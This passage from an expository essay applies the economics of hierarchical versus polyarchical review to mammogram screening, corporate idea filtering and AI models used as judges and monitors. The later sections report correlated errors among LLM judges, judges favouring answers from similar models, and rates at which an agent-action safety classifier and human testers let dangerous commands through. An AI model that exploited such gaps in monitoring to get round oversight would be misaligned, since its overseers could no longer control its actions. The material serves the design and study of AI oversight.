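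A fund with a lead manager is not necessarily a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because the other managers may have no veto. The result fits better with the theory of weighted votes, in which one person should decide alone only if that person's judgement is much better than everyone else's. Xia also finds that funds with lead managers spread their money more widely and take less risk specific to individual stocks, and interprets this as a sign that they select stocks less well. But firms may appoint lead managers for reasons that also affect returns, so the comparison does not prove that lead managers cause the shortfall.

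### Two radiologists, one mammogram

Breast screening is a better test, because radiologists clearly can tell cancerous cases from healthy ones and the two errors have very different consequences. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. "Accepting" a case here means recalling the woman for further tests, so a missed cancer is a false rejection and a needless recall is a false acceptance.

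Two readers form a polyarchy when either can recall a woman without the other's agreement. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screenings in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's verdict. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The first reader made 3.8 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with 6.5 among the second reader's additional recalls.

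Many programmes do not recall every woman whose readers disagree. In Norway, two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either scores it 2 or higher, they decide together whether to recall the woman, with a third radiologist if they cannot agree. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women through this process. The table groups the women by the two radiologists' initial verdicts, where a flag means a score of 2 or higher.

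| First two verdicts | Women | Recalled after discussion | Cancers found | Later cancers among women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 54 |
| One flags | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 340 |
| Neither flags | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 2,385 |

The last column counts cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years or at the next screening. Some of these cancers had not yet developed or were not yet visible when the radiologists read the first mammogram.

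A strict hierarchy would have missed the 697 cancers that only one reader flagged, 23 per cent of those the programme found. A polyarchy would have recalled 30,242 more women than the programme did, of whom only 394 received a cancer diagnosis by the next screening. Through discussion, the readers kept most of the polyarchy's advantage and avoided most of its needless recalls.

This result is evidence against the assumption that reviewers pass on only a verdict. A fixed rule for two readers gives all 35,818 split cases the same outcome, but the radiologists sorted them well. Of the women they recalled after a split verdict, 7.9 per cent had cancer, compared with about 1.3 per cent of those not recalled who were diagnosed by the next screening. The difference is large, though it somewhat overstates how well the radiologists sorted the cases, because recalled women had tests that could find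 a cancer immediately.

Studies elsewhere also find that re-examining split cases helps. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* combines seventeen comparisons of single and double reading, and concludes that double reading raises both cancer detection and recalls. Recalls can fall instead when someone arbitrates between readers who disagree. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that at 33 British screening centres, double reading with arbitration found more cancers among 805,206 women than single reading would have, with fewer recalls. The model predicts this pattern when a third reviewer reads only split cases.

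In a smaller and more recent audit, Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed all 815 split cases from one unit in Northern Ireland over two years. The readers recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. Requiring both readers to agree before a recall would have missed all 40, while recalling all 815 women would have added 503 recalls.

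### How independent are human reviewers?

The same programmes show how far human reviewers are from being independent. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 Dutch screenings read by eight radiologists and, separately, by pairs drawn from 21 radiographers, the staff who take the images. They calculated what would have happened under several rules.

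| Who reads, and when the woman is recalled | Recall rate | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss split cases | 1.36% | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, either can recall | 1.39% | 68.8% |
| One radiologist and a pair of radiographers, any can recall | 1.96% | 75.2% |
| Two radiologists and a pair of radiographers, any can recall | 2.04% | 76.9% |

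Two radiologists, either of whom could recall a patient, caught 68.8 per cent of cancers, compared with 63.9 per cent for one. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught 87 per cent. The second radiologist found 38 cancers that the first had missed, rather than the nearly 180 that independence implies, and added 120 needless recalls rather than roughly 800. Detections and needless recalls both rose, as the model predicts, but by much less.

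Part of the shortfall arises because the total includes cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which no reader could have seen. The second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, although readers tried not to look at it before deciding.

In Norway, two radiologists score each mammogram independently, but they tend to make the same errors. Martiniussen and colleagues' counts imply that each reader flags about 6 per cent of women who have no cancer diagnosis before the next screening. If the readers' errors were independent, both would flag about 1,800 of these women. Both flagged nearly 12,000, which implies an error correlation of about 0.36.

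The corresponding figure for women with cancer depends on how many of the cancers diagnosed before the next screening were already visible. It is about 0.5 if all of them were and about 0.2 if only a quarter were. Reviews of old mammograms usually find a share close to a quarter. We therefore can't tell from these data whether radiologists share more errors on healthy women or on women with cancer, and the answer can affect the choice between a hierarchy and a polyarchy.

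One radiologist and a pair of the Dutch radiographers together caught 75.2 per cent of cancers, compared with 68.8 per cent for two radiologists. This may be partly because people with different training make different mistakes. But the radiographers also recalled patients more readily, so some of the gain comes from a lower threshold for recall.

The radiologists also varied in ability. Individually, they caught between 51.5 and 75 per cent of cancers, and months of experience did not explain the differences. Duijm and colleagues credit 37 cancers to the second reader when pairs discussed the cases they disagreed on, and two dedicated breast specialists found 25 of them. Adding a second reader therefore helped much more in some pairs than in others.

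Reviewers' errors are much closer to independent when they screen studies for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question. Reviewers first read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies might be relevant. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which single reviewers caught 86.6 per cent of the relevant studies and two reviewers caught 97.5 per cent. If one vote is enough to keep a study, two reviewers with independent errors would catch 98.2 per cent, which is within the trial's margin of error.

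Perhaps reviewers missed many of the abstracts through lapses of attention, which two people seldom have on the same abstract, whereas a faint tumour is hard for every radiologist to see. One trial cannot establish this, and single reviewers' error rates vary widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single reviewers missed a median of 5 per cent of relevant studies (range 0 to 58 per cent).

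### Panels that share information

Company panels that choose research projects work even less like the model's isolated reviewers. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examined 556 applications for research funding, decided by eight panels at a large engineering consultancy. The study shows factors that the model leaves out, but it did not compare approval rules, so it cannot show whether a stricter rule leads to more false rejections.

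The panels met to discuss applications, and could grant part of the requested money rather than only accept or reject. Members knew how much of the budget remained, so one project's chances depended on the others. They also read colleagues' comments on each proposal before the meeting. One member, an electrical engineer, said these comments mattered most on unfamiliar subjects. Members who rely on the same expert's comment for the projects they understand least will tend to share that expert's mistakes.

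Criscuolo and colleagues argue that the panels favoured moderately novel projects over both routine and very novel ones. They expected busy panels to be more wary of novelty, and panels with varied expertise, or with a member from the applicant's own office, to be more open to it. If so, a reviewer's p_G and p_B vary with the panel's workload and membership. The same person might reject a good but unusual proposal at the end of a long agenda and approve it on a quieter day.

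### Managers who hold ideas back

Reitzig and Maciejovsky's *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (2015) found evidence that middle managers pass on fewer ideas in steeper hierarchies, contrary to Sah and Stiglitz's prediction. It studied a European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees, which invited all its staff to submit ideas online in 2006. A middle manager read each idea and judged whether it was useful locally, useful across the company, or neither. The manager and local colleagues could pursue a local idea themselves, but superiors reviewed any idea with wider relevance.

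Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas. They measured how steep each business unit's hierarchy was by counting the subdivisions at every level and giving more weight to higher levels. They estimate that adding one manager at the second-highest level of a unit reduces the number of ideas passed up by about 10 per cent. They found no such effect on local decisions, which superiors did not recheck.

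The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because the managers worked in only three business units and the measure of hierarchy therefore takes only three values. The researchers controlled for unit size and for many features of the managers and ideas, but the units could still differ in many other ways. For example, the unit with the steepest hierarchy might have had a narrower product range, so that fewer outside ideas suited it.

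They therefore ran an experiment with 60 students, who played middle managers with either one or two computer-simulated superiors. In each round, participants saw ten ideas, five of them worth pursuing, and could pay to learn more about their quality before deciding which to pass on. When participants were paid only for the organisation's results and what they saved on research, a second superior made almost no difference. They passed on 0.14 more ideas per round, which was not statistically significant. (In an earlier pilot, engineering and science students did pass on more ideas, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted.)

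Two other versions of the experiment gave participants a personal reason to hold ideas back. In one, they lost money if they forwarded a bad idea, to represent the fear of criticism. With a second superior, they forwarded about 0.1 fewer ideas per round. In the other, they paid a fee for every idea they forwarded, good or bad, to represent the trouble of answering superiors' questions without controlling the outcome. With a second superior, they forwarded about two fewer ideas per round.

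Reitzig and Maciejovsky set these costs so that participants would earn more by holding back ideas when they had two superiors. The experiment therefore shows only that such costs could explain the company's data. Participants responded strongly to the fee and only weakly to the fine, which suggests that paperwork may deter managers more than the fear of being wrong.

If managers do hold back, Sah and Stiglitz are wrong about how reviewers adjust, but a hierarchy still makes the error they predict, and makes it more often than their fixed rates imply. In the running example, suppose the first reviewer in a hierarchy passes a tenth fewer projects of each kind to the second. The hierarchy then rejects 42 per cent of good projects instead of 36, and its profit per project falls from 0.275 to about 0.25, no more than a single reviewer would earn.

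## Do AI reviewers behave like the model's reviewers?

Language models now review much of other models' work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying the rewards from which other models learn and monitoring systems in operation among the uses. These reviewers are easier to study than loan officers or fund managers because a researcher can give dozens of them the same items with known answers and record every verdict. However, most of the evidence comes from test questions, and some of it describes models that developers have since replaced.

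### Error rates

Recent AI reviewers easily meet Sah and Stiglitz's condition that reviewers approve good projects more often than bad ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 AI models as reviewers on 2,458 cases. In each case, the reviewer judged whether an AI system's research report or work on a coding task met one specific requirement, such as never revealing the system's hidden instructions. The score is the average of the share of met requirements the reviewer recognises and the share of unmet ones it catches, or (p_G + 1 − p_B)/2. A coin toss would score 50 per cent, and the running example's reviewer would score 75.

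The best model on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7 per cent, and the best on coding, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Human annotators scored 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on coding, but the comparison favours them because the researchers built the answer key from the annotators' own verdicts. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about as good on the coding tasks as the reviewer in the running example. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, scored 51.6 per cent on the research reports, barely better than chance.

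These reviewers' error rates vary with the kind of requirement they judge, so one pair of rates does not describe them well. On the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 per cent on requirements about planning but 72.1 per cent on requirements about tool use. An arrangement that suits one kind of requirement may therefore be wrong for another.

The scores also don't show which error a reviewer makes more often. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and found that the models strongly tended to answer yes. In just over half of the pairs they examined, the two models' rates of false acceptance added up to more than 100 per cent. Reviewers this lenient suit a hierarchy if the pool is balanced. An organisation can also correct the bias directly, because a model, unlike a loan officer, attaches a probability to its "yes", and the organisation can decide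 how high that probability must be.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers adjust their standards to the arrangement, as people should according to the theory. Li and Hai told each model that it was a reviewer on an evaluation board, but they collected the votes once and applied every voting rule to the same votes, so the votes could not vary with the rule.

### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

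Li and Hai's study, from July 2026, is the most direct test of Sah and Stiglitz's rules on AI reviewers. The models had to approve or reject four kinds of item:

- 400 factual claims, each with a sentence of evidence
- 400 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with an alteration that makes them fail a test
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

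Twenty of the 28 models were open-weight, with up to 35 billion parameters. The researchers used the other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, through online services. Each model judged every item four times, once with its randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai measure how far errors coincide by assuming that each model gives an item a hidden score and approves it if the score falls on the right side of a cut-off. They then calculate, separately for good and bad items, how strongly two models' scores must be correlated to produce the joint approvals in the data. This "latent" correlation is higher than ρ, the correlation between verdicts used so far. Across pairs of open-weight models from different families, it averages 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For the running example's reviewers, those values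 correspond to a ρ_G of about 0.35 and a ρ_B of about 0.39, close to the 0.36 that the Norwegian screening data imply for radiologists judging healthy women.

The two averages are so similar that shared errors do little to favour either arrangement. With the example's reviewers, they would raise the value of β below which the polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy from 0.76 to about 0.81. Individual pairs vary more, and Li and Hai found some, especially on facts and misconceptions, whose errors were more closely correlated on bad items, which favours a polyarchy.

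### Copies, relatives and strangers

The simplest way to add a second reviewer is to run the same model again, but this adds very little independent checking. The median latent correlation between two runs of one model was 1.00 (the mean was 0.84), and taking the majority of three runs reduced losses by only 0.001. Letting models reason before they vote helps somewhat. When five models did so on the factual claims, the correlation between runs on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (margin of error 0.60 to 0.98). Different models that reasoned about the same kind of item had a correlation of only 0.38.

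The next step is to use different models from one developer. Studies disagree about how much more an organisation gains by using models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured the errors of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The table compares its results with those of the two other studies. A model family usually means one developer's related models.

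| Study and measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, correlation of errors in internal readings | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Li and Hai, latent correlation on bad items | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Li and Hai's figures show the opposite of the expected pattern, but their pairs of related and unrelated models also differ in the models' size and ability and in the tasks that supplied usable data. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai could not detect any difference between the two groups.

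In an earlier study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did find that models from one company err more alike, as do models with the same underlying design. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and asked how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. (This measure does not translate into ρ. Two reviewers who can only approve or reject always agree when both are wrong.)

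Kim and colleagues also simulated up to twenty employers, each of which ranks applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. An applicant needs only one interview, so the employers form a polyarchy. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview from any of twenty employers. In the simulation, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those were surely poor candidates whom any good reviewer would reject, and the calculation does not distinguish them from good candidates whom every model misjudged.

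### Do better models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right, the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

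Both studies used models available by early 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is thin. For Li and Hai's eight online models, the latent correlation on bad items averaged 0.90 for factual claims and 0.78 for misconceptions, well above the average for the open-weight models, but these figures come from only three and ten pairs respectively. The method cannot handle a model that approves fewer than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of the items of one kind, so it leaves out the reviewers that rarely err, and it had no usable pairs for the programs. Allowing these models to reason changed the correlations by less than the margin of error. None of the studies covers the strongest models released since the summer of 2026.

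*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Forecast errors can also be correlated without a shared mistake. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount.

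### How much a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a whole panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers by the formula Arbuzov uses for panels.

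All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. In two further tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Changing the prompt or the temperature made little difference, and weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

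Kohli's sample contains many sentences on which people disagree. A model that departs from the human majority on such a sentence may have a defensible reading, and nine models that depart from it together may share that reading rather than a mistake. Kohli controls for difficulty by grouping items according to how much the annotators disagreed, and finds that this explains little of the shortfall. But the items that divide people are not necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

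The best model also has an advantage in this comparison, since Kohli picked it after seeing the results. A panel can be worth having if nobody knows in advance which member is best. *SynthAVE* estimates that its 21 reviewers were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but its panel still beat every individual member.

The next table shows how Li and Hai's average correlations would affect the running example. It uses the balanced pool and their model of hidden scores, with a latent correlation of 0.58 on good projects and 0.60 on bad ones.

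| Reviewers and rule | Profit per project, independent errors | Profit per project, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two, both must approve | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| Three, two must approve | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Nine, six must approve | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited number, best rule | 0.50 | 0.31 |

An unlimited number of reviewers with correlated errors earns less than three independent reviewers. The gains from adding reviewers also level off in Li and Hai's own data. When they enlarged committees from 3 models to 25, losses fell by about a fifth on factual claims, 13 per cent on programs and 11 per cent on misconceptions, but rose slightly on the mathematics problems.

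### Which voting rule follows

Li and Hai used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between each pair of models. They used those estimates to choose a voting rule for each committee, then measured the losses on the other half. Their committees had three to nine members, and the stakes ratio β ran from one quarter to four. They compared three ways of setting the number of approvals required.

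A simple majority produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals to suit the stakes and the error rates, as Sah and Stiglitz recommend, cut this to 52.50, even though the calculation wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations cut it further, to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement came from no longer using a simple majority by default. The total improvement was only 2 per cent for committees of repeated runs of one model, compared with 20 per cent for committees that included different models.

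The correlations still changed the choice of rule in 41 per cent of cases, and the running example suggests why. Suppose nine of its reviewers vote. If their errors are independent, the best number of approvals to require is five when β is 0.2 and six when β is 1 or 5, so the stakes hardly matter. With Li and Hai's average correlations, the best number is two when β is 0.2, six when it is 1 and nine when it is 5. An extra approval from a reviewer who tends to agree with the others is weak evidence, so it takes many more approvals to outweigh a large potential loss.

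Wrongly assuming that reviewers err independently can be expensive. At β = 5, a committee that made this assumption would require six approvals and expect to accept 91 per cent of good projects and 2.5 per cent of bad ones. It would actually accept about 79 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, and lose money. If it required unanimity, it would accept only 45 per cent of good projects, but it would still make a profit because it would accept only 4.4 per cent of bad ones.

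These results have several limits. Li and Hai switched off reasoning in the main experiment and asked for a one-word answer, so they measured snap judgements. They tested the rules on items from the same benchmarks as the items used to choose the rules. The estimated correlations were often inconsistent with one another, so they had to adjust about three quarters of the committees' correlation tables before using them. An organisation could copy the method, but it should measure the correlations on its own projects.

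### Accuracy compared with independence

An organisation adding a second AI reviewer may have to choose between one that makes fewer errors and one whose errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Gorbett and colleagues study how often two models both accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. This is the false-acceptance rate of a two-reviewer hierarchy, so it depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors.

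The study used simple classifiers, called probes, to extract the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

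In the running example, a hierarchy of two with a correlation of 0.36 accepts 16.6 per cent of bad projects. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5 per cent. It falls further, to 13.0 per cent, if the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer approves 25 per cent of bad projects instead of 30 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial answer to a problem Arbuzov raised, that agreement between reviewers cannot reveal a bias they share. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and the researchers can detect it without knowing the right answer. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models'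 tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreements in their answers.

### Reviewers that resemble the author

Who submitted a project makes no difference in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but it can with AI reviewers, because a reviewer may miss mistakes that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark answers by 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those of Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

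Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

In the model's terms, p_B is higher for work by a similar author. If the running example's reviewer approved half of a similar author's bad projects instead of 30 per cent, its profit on that work would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 per project. The measurements come from 2024 models. Li and Hai tested newer models, but their results don't show whether the bias persists, because the errors in their programs and mathematics problems were planted, not mistakes a model made in its own work.

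### One person, one machine and a tie-breaker

People may supply some of the independence that a second language model lacks. Berger and colleagues tested a way of combining the two that they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and a machine judge the same case independently.
2. If they agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

This is a two-of-three majority in which a machine takes one of the seats and the last reviewer reads only split cases. At least one person has therefore supported every final verdict. If a person is right with probability p_H and the machine with probability p_M, and all err independently, the tree is right with probability

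p_H p_M + p_H²(1 − p_M) + (1 − p_H)p_M p_H

The first term covers the case in which the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right.

The average number of human reviews per case is one plus the chance that the first person and the machine disagree. If one of the three reviewers in the running example is a machine of equal ability, the tree makes the same decisions as three people would, but with 1.37 human reviews per project instead of 2.37, which saves 42 per cent of the human work.

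Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to recorded judgements from six earlier datasets. Two contained 100 images each of skin lesions, which dermatologists had classified as benign or malignant. The other four covered 54 videos that might be deepfakes, 1,000 defendants who might be rearrested, and two sets of forecasting questions, one of 52 and one of 422. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) to 10.4 (one set of skin images), and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. In five of the six datasets, people's verdicts were more closely correlated with one another than with the machine's.

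The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. Nitzan and Paroush's theory of weighted votes explains how this can happen. The tree gives each member an equal vote, so two weaker members can overrule a much stronger one. Berger and colleagues defend the loss of accuracy by arguing that law, ethics and public trust often require a person to approve the decision.

An organisation using the tree can also control which errors it makes by choosing the probability above which the machine's output counts as a "yes". If this threshold is so low that the output always counts as a yes, one person's yes is enough and the tree becomes a polyarchy of two people. If it is so high that the output never counts as a yes, both people must say yes and the tree becomes a hierarchy. Thresholds in between give compromises between the two, and in every dataset at least one of them produced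 fewer errors of both kinds than the human majority.

Because the researchers assembled the trios from existing records, no tie-breaker knew that a person and a machine had disagreed. A tie-breaker who did know might defer to the machine or distrust it. The machines were mostly image classifiers and statistical models, and the one that predicted rearrest used only a defendant's age and number of earlier crimes. The only language model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, which answered one set of forecasting questions.

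A more accurate machine would improve the tree but could not eliminate its errors. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, each extra percentage point of machine accuracy adds 0.42 points to the tree's accuracy. With a perfect machine the tree would be right 91 per cent of the time, because in the other 9 per cent of cases both people would be wrong and overrule it.

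## How should AI agents that review delegated work be arranged?

An AI agent that runs a large task (an orchestrator) often hands parts of it to other agents (subagents), and someone has to decide whether to use what they produce. In the model's terms, the project is a piece of work or an action that a subagent proposes, such as a code change, a summary of some contracts or a command that deletes files. The reviewers are other agents or people. A false acceptance puts faulty work to use, and a false rejection wastes or at least delays good work.

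The stakes ratio β depends on how often the subagent is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do before someone can undo them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), with deleting rows from a production database at 7. With a scale like this, an organisation can set a separate β for each kind of action.

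Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software with AI agents, already applies less review to actions that a user can easily reverse. In its "auto mode", an agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. An AI classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

### Gates, searches and alarms

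A gate before an irreversible action usually has a high β, which favours a hierarchy. A search for promising ideas usually has a low β, which favours a polyarchy. If ten subagents suggest ways to speed up a program, and a quick experiment can test each suggestion, a false acceptance wastes one experiment but a false rejection may lose the best idea, so any reviewer should be able to send an idea on for testing.

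Sometimes the orchestrator has the resources to pursue only one idea and picks the one with the highest score. That idea will probably be worse than its score suggests because, as Arbuzov points out, the highest of several noisy scores tends to contain a large error in its favour. This method works only if the scorer is reliable at the top of its range. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared picking the top-scored answer with choosing among answers that AI judges had approved. Picking the top-scored answer did better on a set of mathematics problems (86 to 93 per cent correct, against about 81) but worse on difficult science questions (about 43 per cent, against 46 to 49 for a single judge).

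An alarm that lets any agent halt work acts as a hierarchy for that work, because a single reviewer can veto it. If five of the running example's reviewers can each halt a software release, 33 per cent of good releases and 0.2 per cent of bad ones go ahead. The alarm is practical if each agent rarely raises it wrongly, or if a person can quickly dismiss a false one.

Auto mode's classifier shows that a gate can also reasonably be a polyarchy. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, reviews each action. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same evidence, and the system blocks the action only if the second stage objects too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous ones allowed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

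These figures imply that the second stage is worthwhile if β is below about 0.78. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, β exceeds that level only when allowing a dangerous action is more than roughly 780 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. The estimate is rough because the test included only 52 real dangerous actions. Some dangerous actions surely are that bad, and Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier should never approve.

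Putting a person in series with the classifier may add little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would still have let through 110.

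The cause was that the testers approved nearly everything, and their block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Shared error was not the cause, because if the two reviewers had erred independently, about 100 commands would have passed both, close to the actual 110. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so people with more at stake might do better. Still, a reviewer with a p_B of 0.86 is a weak check even if its errors are independent.

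### Choosing an arrangement from a pilot

An organisation can estimate p_G, p_B and both correlations by running its reviewers on past work whose quality it knows. Suppose two AI reviewers judge 200 good and 200 bad pieces of work, and each approves 160 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones.

| Verdicts | Good work | Bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 139 | 34 |
| One approves, one rejects | 42 | 52 |
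| Both reject | 19 | 114 |

As in the running example, each reviewer approves 80 per cent of good work and 30 per cent of bad work. Both reviewers approve 69.5 per cent of the good work, compared with 64 per cent if they erred independently, so the correlation between their decisions on good work, ρ_G, is (0.695 − 0.64)/0.16, or 0.34. Both approve 17 per cent of the bad work, compared with 9 per cent under independence, so ρ_B is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38. Both correlations are close to the averages implied by measurements of AI models.

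With two reviewers, the table already shows the result of each rule. Pairwise correlations are not enough for a larger committee, so the organisation can count how many good and bad pieces of work receive each number of approvals.

Suppose a tenth of the subagents' work is bad, accepting a good piece gains 1, and each review costs 0.02. If both reviewers must approve, they accept on average 625.5 good pieces and 17 bad ones out of 1,000, using 1,750 reviews. The net gain is 590.5 minus 17 times the cost of accepting a bad piece. The net gain under every other rule is also a straight-line function of that cost, and Li and Hai suggest using the points where such lines cross to find the best rule when β is uncertain.

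| Cost of accepting a bad piece | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | Accept without review |
| 1.9 to 6.9 | Either reviewer can approve |
| 6.9 to 8.4 | One reviewer |
| 8.4 to 35 | Both must approve |
| Above 35 | Reject everything, or find better evidence |

β is one ninth of the cost in the left-hand column. The same two reviewers can therefore suit a polyarchy for a draft that someone can easily correct and a hierarchy for a change to a live system. For a still more harmful action, even two approvals are too little evidence.

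The same calculation can include delay. If both reviewers must approve, having them work at the same time instead of one after the other raises the number of reviews from 1,750 to 2,000, which costs another 5 units. About 640 accepted pieces then each wait one round less, so simultaneous review is worthwhile if a round of delay costs more than about 0.008 units per piece.

The organisation should then check whether errors in the estimates would change the choice. With 200 cases of each kind, the cost at which requiring both approvals becomes better than requiring either one could plausibly be about 5 to 10. A single reviewer is a reasonable hedge in that range, because before review costs it always earns halfway between the other two rules. The upper limit of 35 could be anywhere from about 27 to 50, since it depends on just 34 bad pieces that both reviewers approved. If only 5 per cent of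 the work is bad, all the boundaries roughly double. A pilot of this size is too small for very harmful actions, because even if none of the 200 bad pieces passed, the true pass rate for bad work could still be 1.5 per cent.

Iyengar's results support this kind of pilot. The study uses a small labelled sample to choose how many answers to generate, which models to use and how strictly to check the answers. On tasks outside the sample, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Assuming independent errors made the losses 1.2 to 4.8 times as large. The forecasts were often inaccurate, by up to 11 points on average for one set of mathematics problems, but an error that affects every option equally doesn't change which option is best.

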